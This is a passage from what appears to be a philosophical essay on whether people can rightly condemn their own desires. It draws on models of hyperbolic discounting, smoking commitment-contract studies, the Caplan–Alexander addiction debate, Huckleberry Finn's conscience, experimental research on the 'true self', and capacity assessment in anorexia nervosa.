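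With exponential discounting, this reversal cannot happen. The formula is then V = A × d^D, where d is the fraction of value that survives each day. If the smaller reward is t days away, the larger one is worth 100 × d^(t+3) and the smaller one 50 × d^t. The ratio of the two is 2 × d³, which does not depend on t. At every distance, the larger reward is worth about 1.46 times the smaller one if d is 0.9, and about 0.69 times if d is 0.7. An exponential discounter can be extremely impatient, but then she prefers the smaller reward from the start, so she never resolves to wait and later gives in.

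Not every hyperbolic discounter's preference reverses. The values of these two rewards are equal 3 − 1/k days before the smaller one arrives, so a person whose k is a third or less never comes to prefer the 50. The formula also leaves out influences such as the smell of smoke or a bad mood, which can change what someone wants regardless of the delay. Still, it shows that a preference can reverse without either of the faults that Hume recognised, because Marta need not have any false belief and the cigarette is an effective means to what she wants at the party.

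### Which preference may condemn the other

Economists often describe cases like this as a conflict between selves, meaning the same person at different times. The order of the preferences does not tell us which has authority. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of well-being, describes the problems with using order to decide. If we judge every change in a person's desires by the earlier ones, almost any change looks like a loss, because people stop pursuing what they no longer want. By that standard, we should never have given up our childhood wish to be astronauts. If we judge by the later desires, the best possible change is to start wanting whatever already happens. The machine of the title makes this change with a little neurosurgery, and the people who use it lose all motivation to act. So something other than timing has to favour Marta's resolution.

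One way to choose between Marta's preferences is by how long each lasts. For eight of the ten days before the party, and again on the morning after, she prefers not to smoke there. But at the party she can ask why duration should matter, and nothing in her wish for the cigarette commits her to an answer. Duration can also be a poor guide. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, imagines Derek, who falls into a neo-Nazi movement as a teenager and begins to see through it as he matures. Lenman says it would be stupid for Derek to stay a Nazi so as to have one consistent outlook throughout his life. Duration may also give the wrong result for a heavy smoker. Someone with Marta's k who smokes every hour is always within two days of the next cigarette, so she always prefers to smoke that one and always prefers to refuse the ones she might smoke next month.

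Another candidate is calmness, which Hume linked to strength of mind. But a calm person may not understand the craving she is judging. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett 2007) describes a study by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues of 13 people dependent on heroin who were taking buprenorphine, a substitute for it. Over eight weeks, they made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median participant valued the extra dose at $35 just after a regular dose, and at $60 just before one, when craving. When they were craving and could have the extra dose at once, the median rose to $75. The group is tiny, but the gap is large, and it suggests that people who have just had a dose underestimate how much they will want another when it wears off.

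That weakens the case for trusting Marta on the first of the month. A man who agrees in the waiting room to have a tooth drilled without anaesthetic, then begs for anaesthetic once the drilling starts, knows more in the chair than he did outside. But craving also causes errors. At the party, Marta may think that the urge will last until she smokes, or that one cigarette can't lead to another. If being calm would correct such beliefs, she has reason to give weight to her calm preference, because even at the party she wants her beliefs to be true. But if she is right about all the facts and merely agitated, she need not accept the rule that calm preferences win.

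A more promising approach might be to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Derek Parfit suggests this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines that someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and you would always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour. If a life goes better the more desires a person satisfies, with strong desires counting for more, you should accept, because the drug would add a strong, satisfied desire to every day. Parfit expects most people to refuse. You would rather not live as an addict, even with free supplies, and if only global preferences count,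 the satisfied morning desires don't count against that preference, however many there are.

Parfit offered this as a theory of what makes a life go well, and an antirealist who uses it to criticise Marta's craving has to add that global preferences take precedence when she decides what to do. Marta could reject that. If she says that tonight she doesn't care about her life as a whole, the ranking is a standard from outside. But a global preference, unlike a long-lasting or calm one, need not change when the packet appears. If a friend asks Marta while she is holding the cigarette whether she wants to be a smoker at sixty, she will probably still say no. The friend can then appeal to a standard Marta holds now, without relying on what she wanted ten days ago. By that standard, the cigarette is a mistake if it helps to keep her smoking.

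Appealing to a global preference does not help when that preference changes as well. In an example from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He expects to grow conservative in middle age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. The young man and his older self each have a settled view of how his whole life should go, and neither has to accept the other's.

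Lenman treats such conflicts as a kind of politics. His model is contractualism, the theory that I should not treat you in ways I could not justify to you. Applied within one life, it means that I should make choices I could accept from both my present outlook and those I have at other times. A cigarette that Marta cannot defend to herself the next morning fails that test. A resolution so strict that nobody at a party could see the point of it might fail too. She might be able to accept, both at the party and the next morning, a rule like one cigarette at weddings and none at home. Lenman suggests that the nobleman, too, should look for a life that both his younger and his older self could respect. If there is no such life, his problem may have no solution.

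On Lenman's account, Marta should honour these terms at the party because she, like nearly everyone, cares about what she did yesterday and what will happen to her tomorrow. He contrasts people with imaginary creatures he calls Super-Anchorites, who float in a sea full of plankton, wanting only to go on eating. Their concerns at each moment do not extend to any other moment, so they have no use for a bargain with themselves. Lenman, who counts himself a follower of Hume, says that if he had not cared about a stable outlook, he would have been very odd but not necessarily irrational. His criticism relies on no hidden standard, so it has no force against anyone who really doesn't care about a stable outlook.

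The bargain has a second gap. Lenman allows the mature Derek to ignore the objections of his younger, fascist self as unreasonable, just as contractualists ignore unreasonable objections from other people. Derek judges what is unreasonable by his present outlook. Lenman denies that this is circular and compares it to sailors rebuilding a ship at sea, who have to stand on some planks while they replace others. That is a fair reply for Derek, who can explain at length what is wrong with fascism. But Marta could also judge by her present outlook at the party and dismiss the planner of ten days ago as a prude. She usually has no basis for this, because her outlook at the party is the same as her ordinary one. Lenman separates deep splits like the nobleman's from stray moments in which people forget themselves, and he thinks those moments call for something more like policing than negotiation.

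Ainslie describes a bargain that even an impatient person has a motive to keep. Suppose Marta can choose every day between 50 now and 100 three days later. If she decides one day at a time, she always takes the 50. If she has to choose once for fifteen days together, the fifteen smaller rewards are worth about 165.9 to her and the fifteen larger ones about 166.2, so she chooses to wait. She is as impatient as before, but she prefers the larger rewards on the later days, and together those days outweigh her preference for the 50 today. Ainslie calls a policy of choosing this way a personal rule. Taking the 50 today and waiting on the other fourteen days would be worth about 191, more than either fifteen-day option, so the rule works only while Marta believes that if she gives in today she will give in tomorrow too.

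Of these answers, the bargain and the global preference do best, because each can appeal to something Marta accepts while she holds the cigarette. In the table, she still values the larger reward at 25 when the smaller one is in front of her, so she has not stopped caring about it. However, an antirealist cannot show that 25 is the wrong value. It would be wrong if she were committed to weighting all her days equally, but a person might not be. An extreme example is the man who cares nothing about pain on future Tuesdays.

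### What people do about desires they expect to have

This matters more if people actually resist their own future desires. People who expect their preferences to reverse, and who side with the earlier one, should be willing to pay to bind themselves, as the nobleman did with his document. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested this with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A local bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an interest-free account where they could deposit money for six months. If they then passed a urine test for nicotine, they got all their money back. If they failed or did not turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

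Eighty-three people signed, or 11%. Most of them accepted the bank's offer to collect deposits weekly. Only 4% signed among smokers who would have had to take the money to a branch themselves. The average customer ended up with about 550 pesos (some $11) at stake, which Giné and colleagues put very roughly at a fifth of a month's income. Two thirds of the customers lost their deposits.

Even so, the offer worked. In a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake, between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, and the pass rate among smokers who had been made the offer was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the smokers the bank could not find. A third group got wallet cards with pictures of black lungs and rotten teeth. Nearly everyone accepted a card, but only about 6% later said they had used it actively, and the cards had no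 detectable effect on smoking. If the smokers had kept smoking because they did not know the risks, the pictures should have helped more.

*Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) compared how often 397 American smokers expected to abstain with how often they did. At the start, more than half of the control group said they would quit within six months. Each week for twelve weeks, the smokers reported whether they had smoked, and a random selection had to prove it with a saliva test. In some weeks they could earn money by abstaining, and the researchers asked them beforehand what such offers were worth to them. Someone certain to abstain should value a promise of $50 for abstaining at close to $50, so the researchers could infer from the answers how likely the smokers thought they were to abstain. The smokers overestimated their chance by nearly 40 percentage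 points.

Chaloupka and colleagues explain this with a simplified relative of the hyperbola, in which every reward that is not immediate is multiplied by an extra fixed factor, β. They estimate that β averages 0.67 for these smokers, and that the smokers believe it is about 0.85. Suppose Marta can have 75 on a given night or 100 the next day, with no other discounting. A week before, both rewards shrink by the same factor, so she prefers the 100. She expects to wait when the night comes, because she thinks the 100 will then feel like 85. But it feels like 67, so she takes the 75.

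They calculate that continued smoking costs these smokers about $414 a week by the standard of their own long-run preferences, and say that this avoids imposing outside judgements. But the calculation uses only the preferences that smokers have when the cigarette is not near and would have once free of addiction. An economist who used the preferences they have while lighting up would find no loss from present bias. The figure shows how much depends on which preferences have authority, but it can't settle that question.

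Something similar happens with phones. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, in *Digital Addiction* (2022), followed about 2,000 American smartphone users and let some of them set limits on their own future screen time. Nobody paid these users to set limits, and their use fell substantially. Temporarily paying people to use social media less also reduced their use after the payments ended. The paper estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, a figure that depends on its model of how people choose. The limits are easier to interpret, since a person who sets one is acting against a desire she expects to have later.

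### Caplan and Alexander on the wish to quit

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people too readily take the wish to quit at face value. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan 2006) draws on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a myth, and on the distinction in economics between what people prefer and what they are able to do. Flu reduces what a person can do, but Caplan considers alcoholism an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things, including family and career, and he sees nothing irrational in that. By his test, an alcoholic who would stop drinking at gunpoint was able to stay sober all along. Much milder incentives often work too, and drug users buy less when prices rise.

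Caplan thinks alcoholics who say they hate drinking do so because expressing regret is an excellent way to escape blame. He adds that they need not be consciously lying, since people who don't want to go to a party say "I can't come" without feeling that they are deceiving anyone.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has been replying to Caplan since 2015. His *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* describes a man who joins Alcoholics Anonymous, goes to three meetings a week for three years, gets drunk after one terrible day and then attempts suicide out of shame. If the man was only pretending to want to quit, he went to extreme lengths to keep up the pretense, when hardly anybody would have blamed him for a single night of drinking.

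Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, disputes Caplan's test, which treats behavior as a preference if the person would stop it at gunpoint. Alexander once had shingles without a visible rash and could not stop scratching, though he would certainly have stopped at gunpoint. Caplan's test implies that shingles had merely given him a taste for scratching. Alexander proposes instead to call the preferences people want to have goals, and the ones they would rather not have urges. In his simplified picture, the brain carries out whichever is strongest at the moment. An alcoholic might have a goal of staying sober with a strength of 120 and an urge to drink with a strength of 180. Therapy, a threat from his boss, a deposit he will lose if he drinks and a book by Ainslie raise the goal to 190, and he stops. Then a friend dies and he drifts away from his meetings. The goal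 falls to 170, the urge rises to 200, and he drinks again. A gun would also strengthen his goal, so the fact that he would stop at gunpoint does not show that he could easily have stopped without it.

In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander adds that there is no sharp line between preferences and inabilities. A man who normally tires after five kilometres might manage 7.1 if a demon threatened his family, then collapse at 7.2. It is hard to believe that only a preference normally keeps him from reaching 7.1 kilometres, while something entirely different keeps him from reaching 7.2.

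Caplan accepts that people have preferences about their preferences. In a 2019 post on the economics site Econlib, he bets that many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving if they could. He thinks this changes nothing, because almost everyone would like to be less lazy or more patient, and "you still are the preferences you really have." In 2006 he had conceded that a model of several selves might suit the moderate user who says he wants to quit, though not the hardened addict who only wants to be left alone. He thinks such models matter little in practice, and cites StickK, a website where people pledge money that they lose if they fail to keep a resolution. If many people were really at war with their future selves, he says, StickK would be a technology giant. An earlier Econlib post (2014) made the same point when StickK had about $17 million at stake and took credit for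 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked.

The Philippine experiment counts against the idea that the wish to quit is only talk, though Karlan and Zinman both had ties to stickK. Smokers who agreed to forfeit their own money if they failed were not just making excuses, and two thirds of them lost their deposits. It is less clear how much the 89% who did not sign up wanted to quit. Some of them surely wanted to as little as Caplan suspects, and while 73% of the smokers offered the account wanted to stop at some point in their lives, only 18% wanted to stop now. But we would also expect low demand for such contracts from people like those Chaloupka and colleagues studied. Marta, who believes that she will wait for the 100, would not pay anything to be forced to wait. A smoker who knows herself better may foresee that she would fail anyway and lose the money. StickK's customers are the people in between,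 who doubt they would quit unaided but think a contract would be enough.

Caplan and Alexander disagree less about what addicts are able to do than the length of their exchange suggests, since Alexander assumes in his own calculations that addicts respond to incentives. The findings above cannot settle which of Marta's preferences should count. Caplan sides with the one she acts on, and Alexander with the one she would choose to have.

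Alexander's choice fits self-criticism better, since people who condemn a craving are speaking for the preference they would keep. But Caplan has a good objection: he bets that in the intolerant world of 1960, most gay people would have pressed a button to become straight. By Alexander's definition, their attraction to their own sex would then be an urge and their wish to be rid of it a goal, like the alcoholic's craving and wish to quit. Alexander accepts that this is awkward and says that no definition will sort every case as we would like. An antirealist can grant that a gay man in 1960 who condemned his own desires was applying a standard he really held, without accepting that the standard was good because he would have kept it.

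## Huckleberry Finn: when the value is worse than the desire it condemns

Huck Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the free states, Jim says he will earn the money to buy his wife, and that if the owner of their children won't sell them, he will get an abolitionist to steal them. This horrifies Huck, who has grown up believing that anyone who helps a slave escape is robbing the owner. Miss Watson, who owns Jim, has never done Huck any harm. He sets out in the canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what he believes is right.

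Much later, two swindlers sell Jim to a farmer, and Huck tries again. He writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, and he feels washed clean of sin. But then he remembers the journey, and how Jim used to take Huck's turn on watch so that Huck could go on sleeping. He tears up the letter and says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell." He still thinks that sending it would have been right and that he is wicked.

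The invented scores used to explain what was wrong with taking heroin also fit Huck. Protecting Jim gets 9 for pull and 2 for worth, and turning him in gets 4 and 8. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, Huck wishes a different desire would win. If a desire is at fault whenever it conflicts with something its owner values more, Huck's sympathy is at fault and he should have sent the letter.

Hardly any reader agrees that Huck's kindness is wrong. The critic James Cox, quoted in an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, wrote in 1966 that when Huck chooses hell "we fatally approve, and approve morally". So an antirealist who relies on people's higher-priority values to condemn the addict's craving has to explain why Huck's values do not condemn his kindness in the same way.

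### Bennett's three consciences

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and ran the Nazi concentration camps, and whose principles Bennett also thinks bad. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for having stood among heaps of corpses and remained decent, and Bennett mentions evidence that the killing made Himmler ill. Himmler apparently felt some of what Huck felt, regarded it as a weakness and overcame it. If values always outrank desires, he did what the addict tries and fails to do. Hume's phrase "strength of mind", which describes calm passions prevailing over violent ones, would also seem to fit him.

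The other man is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who believed that God justly torments the damned forever. Bennett finds no sign that Edwards had to overcome any pity for them, and thinks him worse off than Himmler in that respect.

Bennett reads Huck's sympathy for Jim as a feeling, not a moral judgement, so Huck loses every argument he has with himself. He can give reasons for turning Jim in, such as Miss Watson's ownership of Jim and the teaching of the Sunday school, but against them he can say only that he couldn't do it. Bennett does not conclude that feelings should always win. A mother's sympathy for a sick child who is terrified of the doctor inclines her to keep the doctor away, but she should hand the child over. Principles are useful because sympathy can be short-sighted, or can fail when a person is tired or far from those who suffer. Bennett recommends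 checking principles against one's sympathies, since a principle can become impossible to hold once a person sees and feels what it leads to.

Bennett admits that when he calls any of the three moralities bad, he can only mean that it is one "whose principles I deeply disapprove of", and that he cannot prove his own to be better. A realist would want the verdict on Himmler to rest on more than this. An antirealist can follow Bennett's example and give the verdict without claiming anything more.

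### Arpaly on acting against one's best judgment

Bennett praises Huck's sympathy but does not say that it was reasonable. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives an argument that it was. A person's best judgment is their conclusion about what they should do, all things considered. Philosophers have usually thought that acting against it is irrational, whatever the judgment is. Arpaly replies that the judgment is only one of a person's beliefs and may fit badly with the rest.

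Arpaly's main example is Emily, who has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. When she starts, she grows restless, sad and unmotivated. The programme does not suit her talents or what she enjoys, and she would see this if she thought about it well, but she doesn't. She eventually quits, and accuses herself of giving in to an irrational impulse. Arpaly argues that quitting was more rational than staying, because Emily's feelings were responding to good reasons that her judgment had ignored. If she had quit only because of a bad night's sleep, she would have been lucky rather than rational.

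This argument doesn't need stance-independent truths, since everything that counts against the doctorate comes from Emily's own talents and preferences. It also removes the assumption that caused the trouble with Huck, that the desire is always at fault when it conflicts with judgment.

But it gives Emily little help at the time. Arpaly distinguishes an account of when people act rationally from a manual for doing so. "Disregard your best judgment when it is mistaken" is useless in a manual, because anyone who holds a judgment thinks it is correct. An observer can say that Emily did well, as can Emily a year later, but on the day she quits she can only reproach herself.

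In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), a book about moral credit, Arpaly thinks Bennett makes Huck's sympathy too blind. During the weeks on the raft, Huck hears about Jim's hopes and fears and finds them much like his own. He comes to see Jim as a person, without ever putting it into words, and so cannot report him. Someone who kept quiet because he hates scenes would deserve less credit, since his reluctance would have nothing to do with what is wrong with handing Jim over.

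An antirealist can accept the psychology but has to be careful with the phrase "what is wrong with handing Jim over". Emily's reasons come from her own concerns. On Arpaly's account, Huck deserves credit because he responds to what makes his act right. A realist will say that what makes it right is a fact about Jim that holds whether or not anybody cares. An antirealist has to base the act's rightness on Huck's other attitudes or on the values of the person giving him credit.

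In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that the end of the novel undermines both readings. In the last chapters, Tom Sawyer turns the rescue of Jim into a game modelled on adventure stories. Huck could let Jim out of the hut where the farmer is holding him, but he follows Tom's plan while Jim stays chained up among rats and spiders for about three weeks. A boy who had fully grasped that Jim was a person like himself would hardly have put up with this. Huck's principles haven't changed either, since he is shocked that someone as respectable as Tom would help to free a slave. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to escape the bad assumptions they grew up with. Sympathy made Huck tear up one letter, but without deliberation it did not give him a view he could apply the following month.

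### What an antirealist can say about Huck

One answer is that a principle doesn't outrank a desire just because the person endorses it on reflection. When Huck reflects, he mostly repeats what adults have told him. He resembles the man in Watson's example who is still averse to divorce because of his upbringing, an aversion Watson counted as a desire, not a value. But that man no longer sees any reason against divorce, whereas Huck thinks the case against helping Jim is a good one. Huck's upbringing also has something to do with his sympathy, since he knows what it is like to be locked up by his violent father.

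A better reason to deny the principle rank is that it depends on false beliefs. Huck assumes that Black people care less for their families than white people do, and he is surprised when Jim weeps at night for his wife and children. The defences of slavery he has heard are full of such claims. Hume's first fault, a belief in something that does not exist, can underlie a value as easily as a craving. If Huck would give up the principle once he had the facts, an antirealist who gives authority to idealized desires can side with his sympathy.

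Realists find this too dependent on luck. A slaveholder might correct every one of his factual mistakes and still think that property comes first, and his principle would then keep its authority. Realists think the principle was bad before anyone tested it and would still be bad if it passed. The antirealist could add seeing Jim as he deserves to the list of improvements, but deciding what Jim deserves already requires the verdict that the test was meant to reach.

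On a second answer, a person tests all their attitudes together, and any of them can count against any other, so a desire can count against a value. The aim is what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which general principles and responses to particular cases support one another. Many of Huck's attitudes favor helping Jim. He promised at the start not to tell on him, even though people would despise him as an abolitionist. He is grateful to Jim, he hates confinement, and he is sickened when a mob tars and feathers the two swindlers who sold Jim. The attitudes on the other side are a rule about property, a fear of hell and a wish to be respectable. Huck's principle looks isolated among his attitudes, much as Emily's belief about chemistry does among hers.

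This lets an antirealist treat Huck and the addict differently without judging the merits of their desires from outside. The addict's craving conflicts with his love for his daughter, his plans and his wish to keep his promises, and nothing else he cares about supports it. The criticism is less clear when other concerns do support the craving, as with the man whose heroin dulls his pain and brings him company. A desire's position in a hierarchy matters less than how much of the person's outlook would have to change if that desire won out.

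Judging Huck's attitudes only by how well they fit together also has a drawback. Huck could make them fit by suppressing his sympathy, as Himmler seems to have tried to do, training himself to feel less until his feelings no longer resisted his principles. If a harsher upbringing had left Huck with one twinge of pity and a hundred attitudes that favour slavery, he should, by the same procedure, ignore the twinge. A realist says that the twinge would still be right because it responds to something about Jim, but an antirealist who relies only on the fit among Huck's attitudes has to reject it. Realists often recommend the same procedure, and they too can test attitudes only against other attitudes. But they treat the result as evidence about a truth independent of those attitudes, so they can say that the harsher Huck reasoned well and reached a false conclusion.

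Antirealists can still call Huck's principle vile by their own values, and can admit that Huck does not share them. A quasi-realist can add that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, in the same sense that Blackburn says kicking dogs would be. This criticism applies to the harsher Huck and to Himmler as easily as to Twain's Huck. Realists object that it is symmetrical, since Miss Watson condemns the reader by her values just as the reader condemns her by theirs, and no fact favours either. An antirealist can answer that the two sides look alike only to somebody with no moral views, and that nobody judges slavery from that position. But this answer does not make Miss Watson irrational, and it does not give Huck anything he could say to himself on the raft.

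Testing the whole set is therefore the most useful of the three for self-criticism. It would let Huck condemn his principle by standards he already holds. He never does so, and Clarke is right that this matters, because a criticism available to him did not change how he saw himself.

### Which desires people count as someone's own

Many people would say that the sympathy is the real Huck and the principle is something his town taught him. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested when people make this kind of judgment. Participants were more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad, and their own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be.

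In one of their experiments, some participants read about a man in much the same position as Huck, an evangelical Christian who was attracted to men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexual behaviour but concluded on reflection that there was nothing wrong with it. Both groups had to say whether the man's belief was part of his true self. If people located the true self in reflection, they would say yes in both cases, and if they located it in feeling, they would say no in both. Liberals instead tended to say that the tolerant belief belonged to the true self and the intolerant one did not. Conservatives tended to say the opposite.

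Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the two other experiments with 803 Americans in a registered report, a study whose design reviewers approve before the data come in. Participants read about people who had changed, and rated on a nine-point scale how far each person was now being true to their deepest self. Changes for the better averaged 6.81, neutral changes, such as switching from one kind of computer to another, 5.74, and changes for the worse 5.23. When a police officer reformed, about 79% of participants attributed the change to the officer's true self, but only about half did when an officer went bad. One exception was the story about a boss, where more people saw the true self in the change for the worse (59%) than in the change for the better (44%).

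The political difference was much larger than in the original:

| Participants | Rating for changes liberals favour | Rating for changes conservatives favour |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Conservatives were expected to favour changes such as an atheist becoming religious or a gay person becoming heterosexual, and liberals to favour changes such as a sexist becoming egalitarian. Lee and Feldman left out the experiment on the man in conflict, partly because they thought attitudes to religion in the United States were too sensitive and were changing too fast. Their replication therefore supports the general pattern, but the evidence for the case closest to Huck's still comes from the original study.

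Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave 54 undergraduates a story loosely based on Huck, taken from a 2009 study by Knobe and Roedder. In one version, a man believes in racial discrimination but sometimes feels drawn towards equality, acts on the feeling, and wishes he could stop. In the other, he believes in equality and feels drawn towards discrimination. Participants rated whether he "actually values" the thing his feelings draw him to, from 1 for strong agreement to 9 for strong disagreement. They agreed more when the feeling favoured equality (an average of 4.41) than when it favoured discrimination (6.63). Their ratings of his beliefs hardly differed between the versions, so they hadn't misunderstood what he believed.

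Participants used the word "values" partly according to whether they themselves approved. That is awkward for Watson, who separates valuing from desiring by the agent's attitude, not the observer's. Still, 4.41 is only slightly on the agreeing side of the midpoint, so participants only leaned towards thinking that the Huck-like man valued equality.

The same paper reports an experiment that bears on Huck's belief that he was weak. It gave 139 people stories about men who go against their own decisions, such as an assassin. When the assassin had resolved to give up killing but then killed for money, participants rated his weakness of will at 5.73 out of 9 on average. When he had resolved to kill but looked for honest work instead because the thought that killing is wrong moved him, the average was 2.74. Most people would presumably not call Huck weak-willed either, although he goes against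 his own judgment just as the addict does.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe attribute all these results to a belief that everyone is good deep down. To test this, they told 570 people that the man in the story was, in his very essence, either good or evil. Across four kinds of judgment, the description shifted people's answers in the expected direction, but for judgments about what he valued the shift was only a tenth of a standard deviation. With roughly 70 people in each group, that could easily be chance. The evidence for their explanation is therefore weakest for judgments about values, which matter most for Huck's case.

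### The reversed heroin case

Philosophers who follow Frankfurt instead say that the addict's craving seems foreign to him because he rejects it. Joshua Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, tests this with two cases. In the first, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving is not part of her true self. In the second, she feels a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends are using it and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion as completely as she rejected the craving, but people do not conclude that it is foreign to her.

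Knobe infers that people place the craving outside her because they think it is bad, not because she rejects it. To isolate the effect of rejection, he proposes a case in which neither desire seems better than the other. A student is drawn to one university subject and reads about it late into the night, but thinks that she ought to concentrate on another. Knobe reports that most people then see the urge, not the considered view, as coming from her true self. He suggests that philosophers mistook a correlation for a cause, because the desires that people reject in real life are usually bad.

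His title overstates the evidence. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies on drugs and identity, with 3,620 participants in total. In the last, 636 people read about a man whose character changed for better or worse after he took a medication, and who had or had not wanted to become that sort of person. They rated how far he had moved from his true self on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 55 when he became better and 81 when he became worse. It was 59 when he had wanted the change and 74 when he had not. By the paper's measure of effect size, the moral direction of the change mattered three times as much as his wanting it. But his wanting it also mattered, as a theory like Frankfurt's predicts.

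People also may not generally side with the urge in neutral cases. The supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, a paper on how people interpret conflicts between gut and head, describes a study of 1,199 participants that varied whether a person's gut or head favoured doing something, and whether the act was neutral, such as buying a sandwich, or bad, such as stealing one. In the neutral cases, about 55% of those who saw a true preference attributed it to the gut and 43% to the head, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the act was bad made a much bigger difference. On a seven-point scale of how much the person truly wanted to do it, neutral acts averaged 3.98 and bad ones 2.63.

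In half of the design, participants imagined that the conflict was their own, which is closer to self-criticism than the other experiments came. The effect was stronger there, with participants rating their own true preference for bad acts at 2.31, against 2.95 for somebody else's. People seem unaware that they judge this way. In a follow-up with 200 participants, 56% said that gut instinct generally reveals what a person truly prefers, 30% said deliberate thought, and only 11.5% said whatever is good or right.

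If people decide that a desire is foreign largely because they already think it bad, its foreignness cannot be what makes it bad. This is a problem for an antirealist who defends the addict's self-criticism by saying that the craving has no authority because it isn't really his. The addict would be disowning the craving because he had already condemned it.

### Tracking the good or projecting one's values

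A realist might read these experiments as evidence that people recognise real goodness in others even when it conflicts with what those others believe. On that reading, participants see something in the Huck-like man that he has missed. The rival reading is that people attribute their own values to strangers. The split between liberals and conservatives seems to favour the second reading, since the same man cannot have both a tolerant true self and an intolerant one.

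However, the split is a weak argument against realism. People also disagree about the age of the earth, and some of them are wrong. Anyone who tries to track what is good has to rely on their own beliefs about it, so both readings predict that answers will vary with those beliefs. To test which reading is right, an experimenter would need to vary what is good while holding constant what everybody thinks is good, and nobody can do this without first settling the question.

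The results do cast doubt on something narrower, readers' judgments about which traits lie deep in Huck's character. Whether a belief lies deep in a man's character seems to be a question about his psychology, so the politics of a stranger judging him should be irrelevant. Unless goodness is part of what makes a trait deep, participants are using their moral opinions to answer a psychological question. So when a reader says that sympathy is "the real Huck", the remark is better evidence of the reader's values than of Huck's.

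These findings don't settle what Huck may say about himself. Participants in the studies stand outside the conflict, and their answers rest on values that the person in it may lack. Most people in Huck's home town would presumably have favoured posting the letter. Huck is trying to decide whether to post it, and learning that most readers would place his sympathy in his true self would give him no reason to change his mind unless he already trusted those readers about right and wrong, or cared more about being true to himself than about being good.

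The real people on whom such stories are modelled may not want an answer to the observers' question. Knobe wrote about Mark Pierpont, who was attracted to men and had devoted himself to the "ex-gay" movement. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes a reply by the writer Noah Millman, who would bet that from Pierpont's own perspective the real him is "the one in conflict". If Millman is right, both the desire and the belief that condemns it are Pierpont's. He can then criticise his attraction by his religious principles, as Huck criticised his sympathy, and he can also criticise the principles by what they are doing to his life.

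## The person who starves rather than gain weight

The heroin user and Huck each condemn one of their own desires. In anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people eat dangerously little and dread gaining weight, the dangerous desire can be the one from which a person condemns her other desires. Gadsby (2025) writes in *Pathologizing Values* that many sufferers think thinness more important than school, work, relationships and their own health. Antirealists usually advise people to side with what they value more. If someone really ranks her values that way, following this advice would mean continuing to starve, resisting hunger as an addict might resist a craving, and treating a meal as a lapse.

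### What patients say about their values

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, working with Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Raymond Fitzpatrick, interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. The patients also took the MacCAT-T, the most widely used test of whether a patient can decide about her own treatment. The interviewer checks whether she understands the facts, sees that they apply to her, can reason with them and can state a choice. As *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* explains, the interviewer assesses how she decides, whatever she decides.

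Tan's patients could do well on this test and still have serious trouble with the decision. They described unusual values, cared less than before about other parts of their lives, and had come to see the illness as part of who they were. *But I Don't Feel It* (Vollmann 2006), a commentary on the study, reports that Tan found no relationship between the patients' scores and the difficulties they described, though ten people are too few for statistical analysis. With dementia, depression and schizophrenia, the MacCAT-T had usually classed more patients as impaired than doctors did using their own judgement, so it was surprising that it seemed to miss something in anorexia.

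Adults with a longer illness often pass too. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity, and 43 had it according to the MacCAT-T.

Patients disagree about whether the illness belongs to them. Medical Xpress (2011) summarises a study in which many participants saw anorexia as separate from their real self, and some described a power struggle between the two. The researchers found this hopeful, because patients may find it easier to overcome behaviour they think of as foreign. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* quotes a patient who felt that "there's two voices in my head sometimes". One told her that she really did want treatment, and the other, much louder, told her that she was fat.

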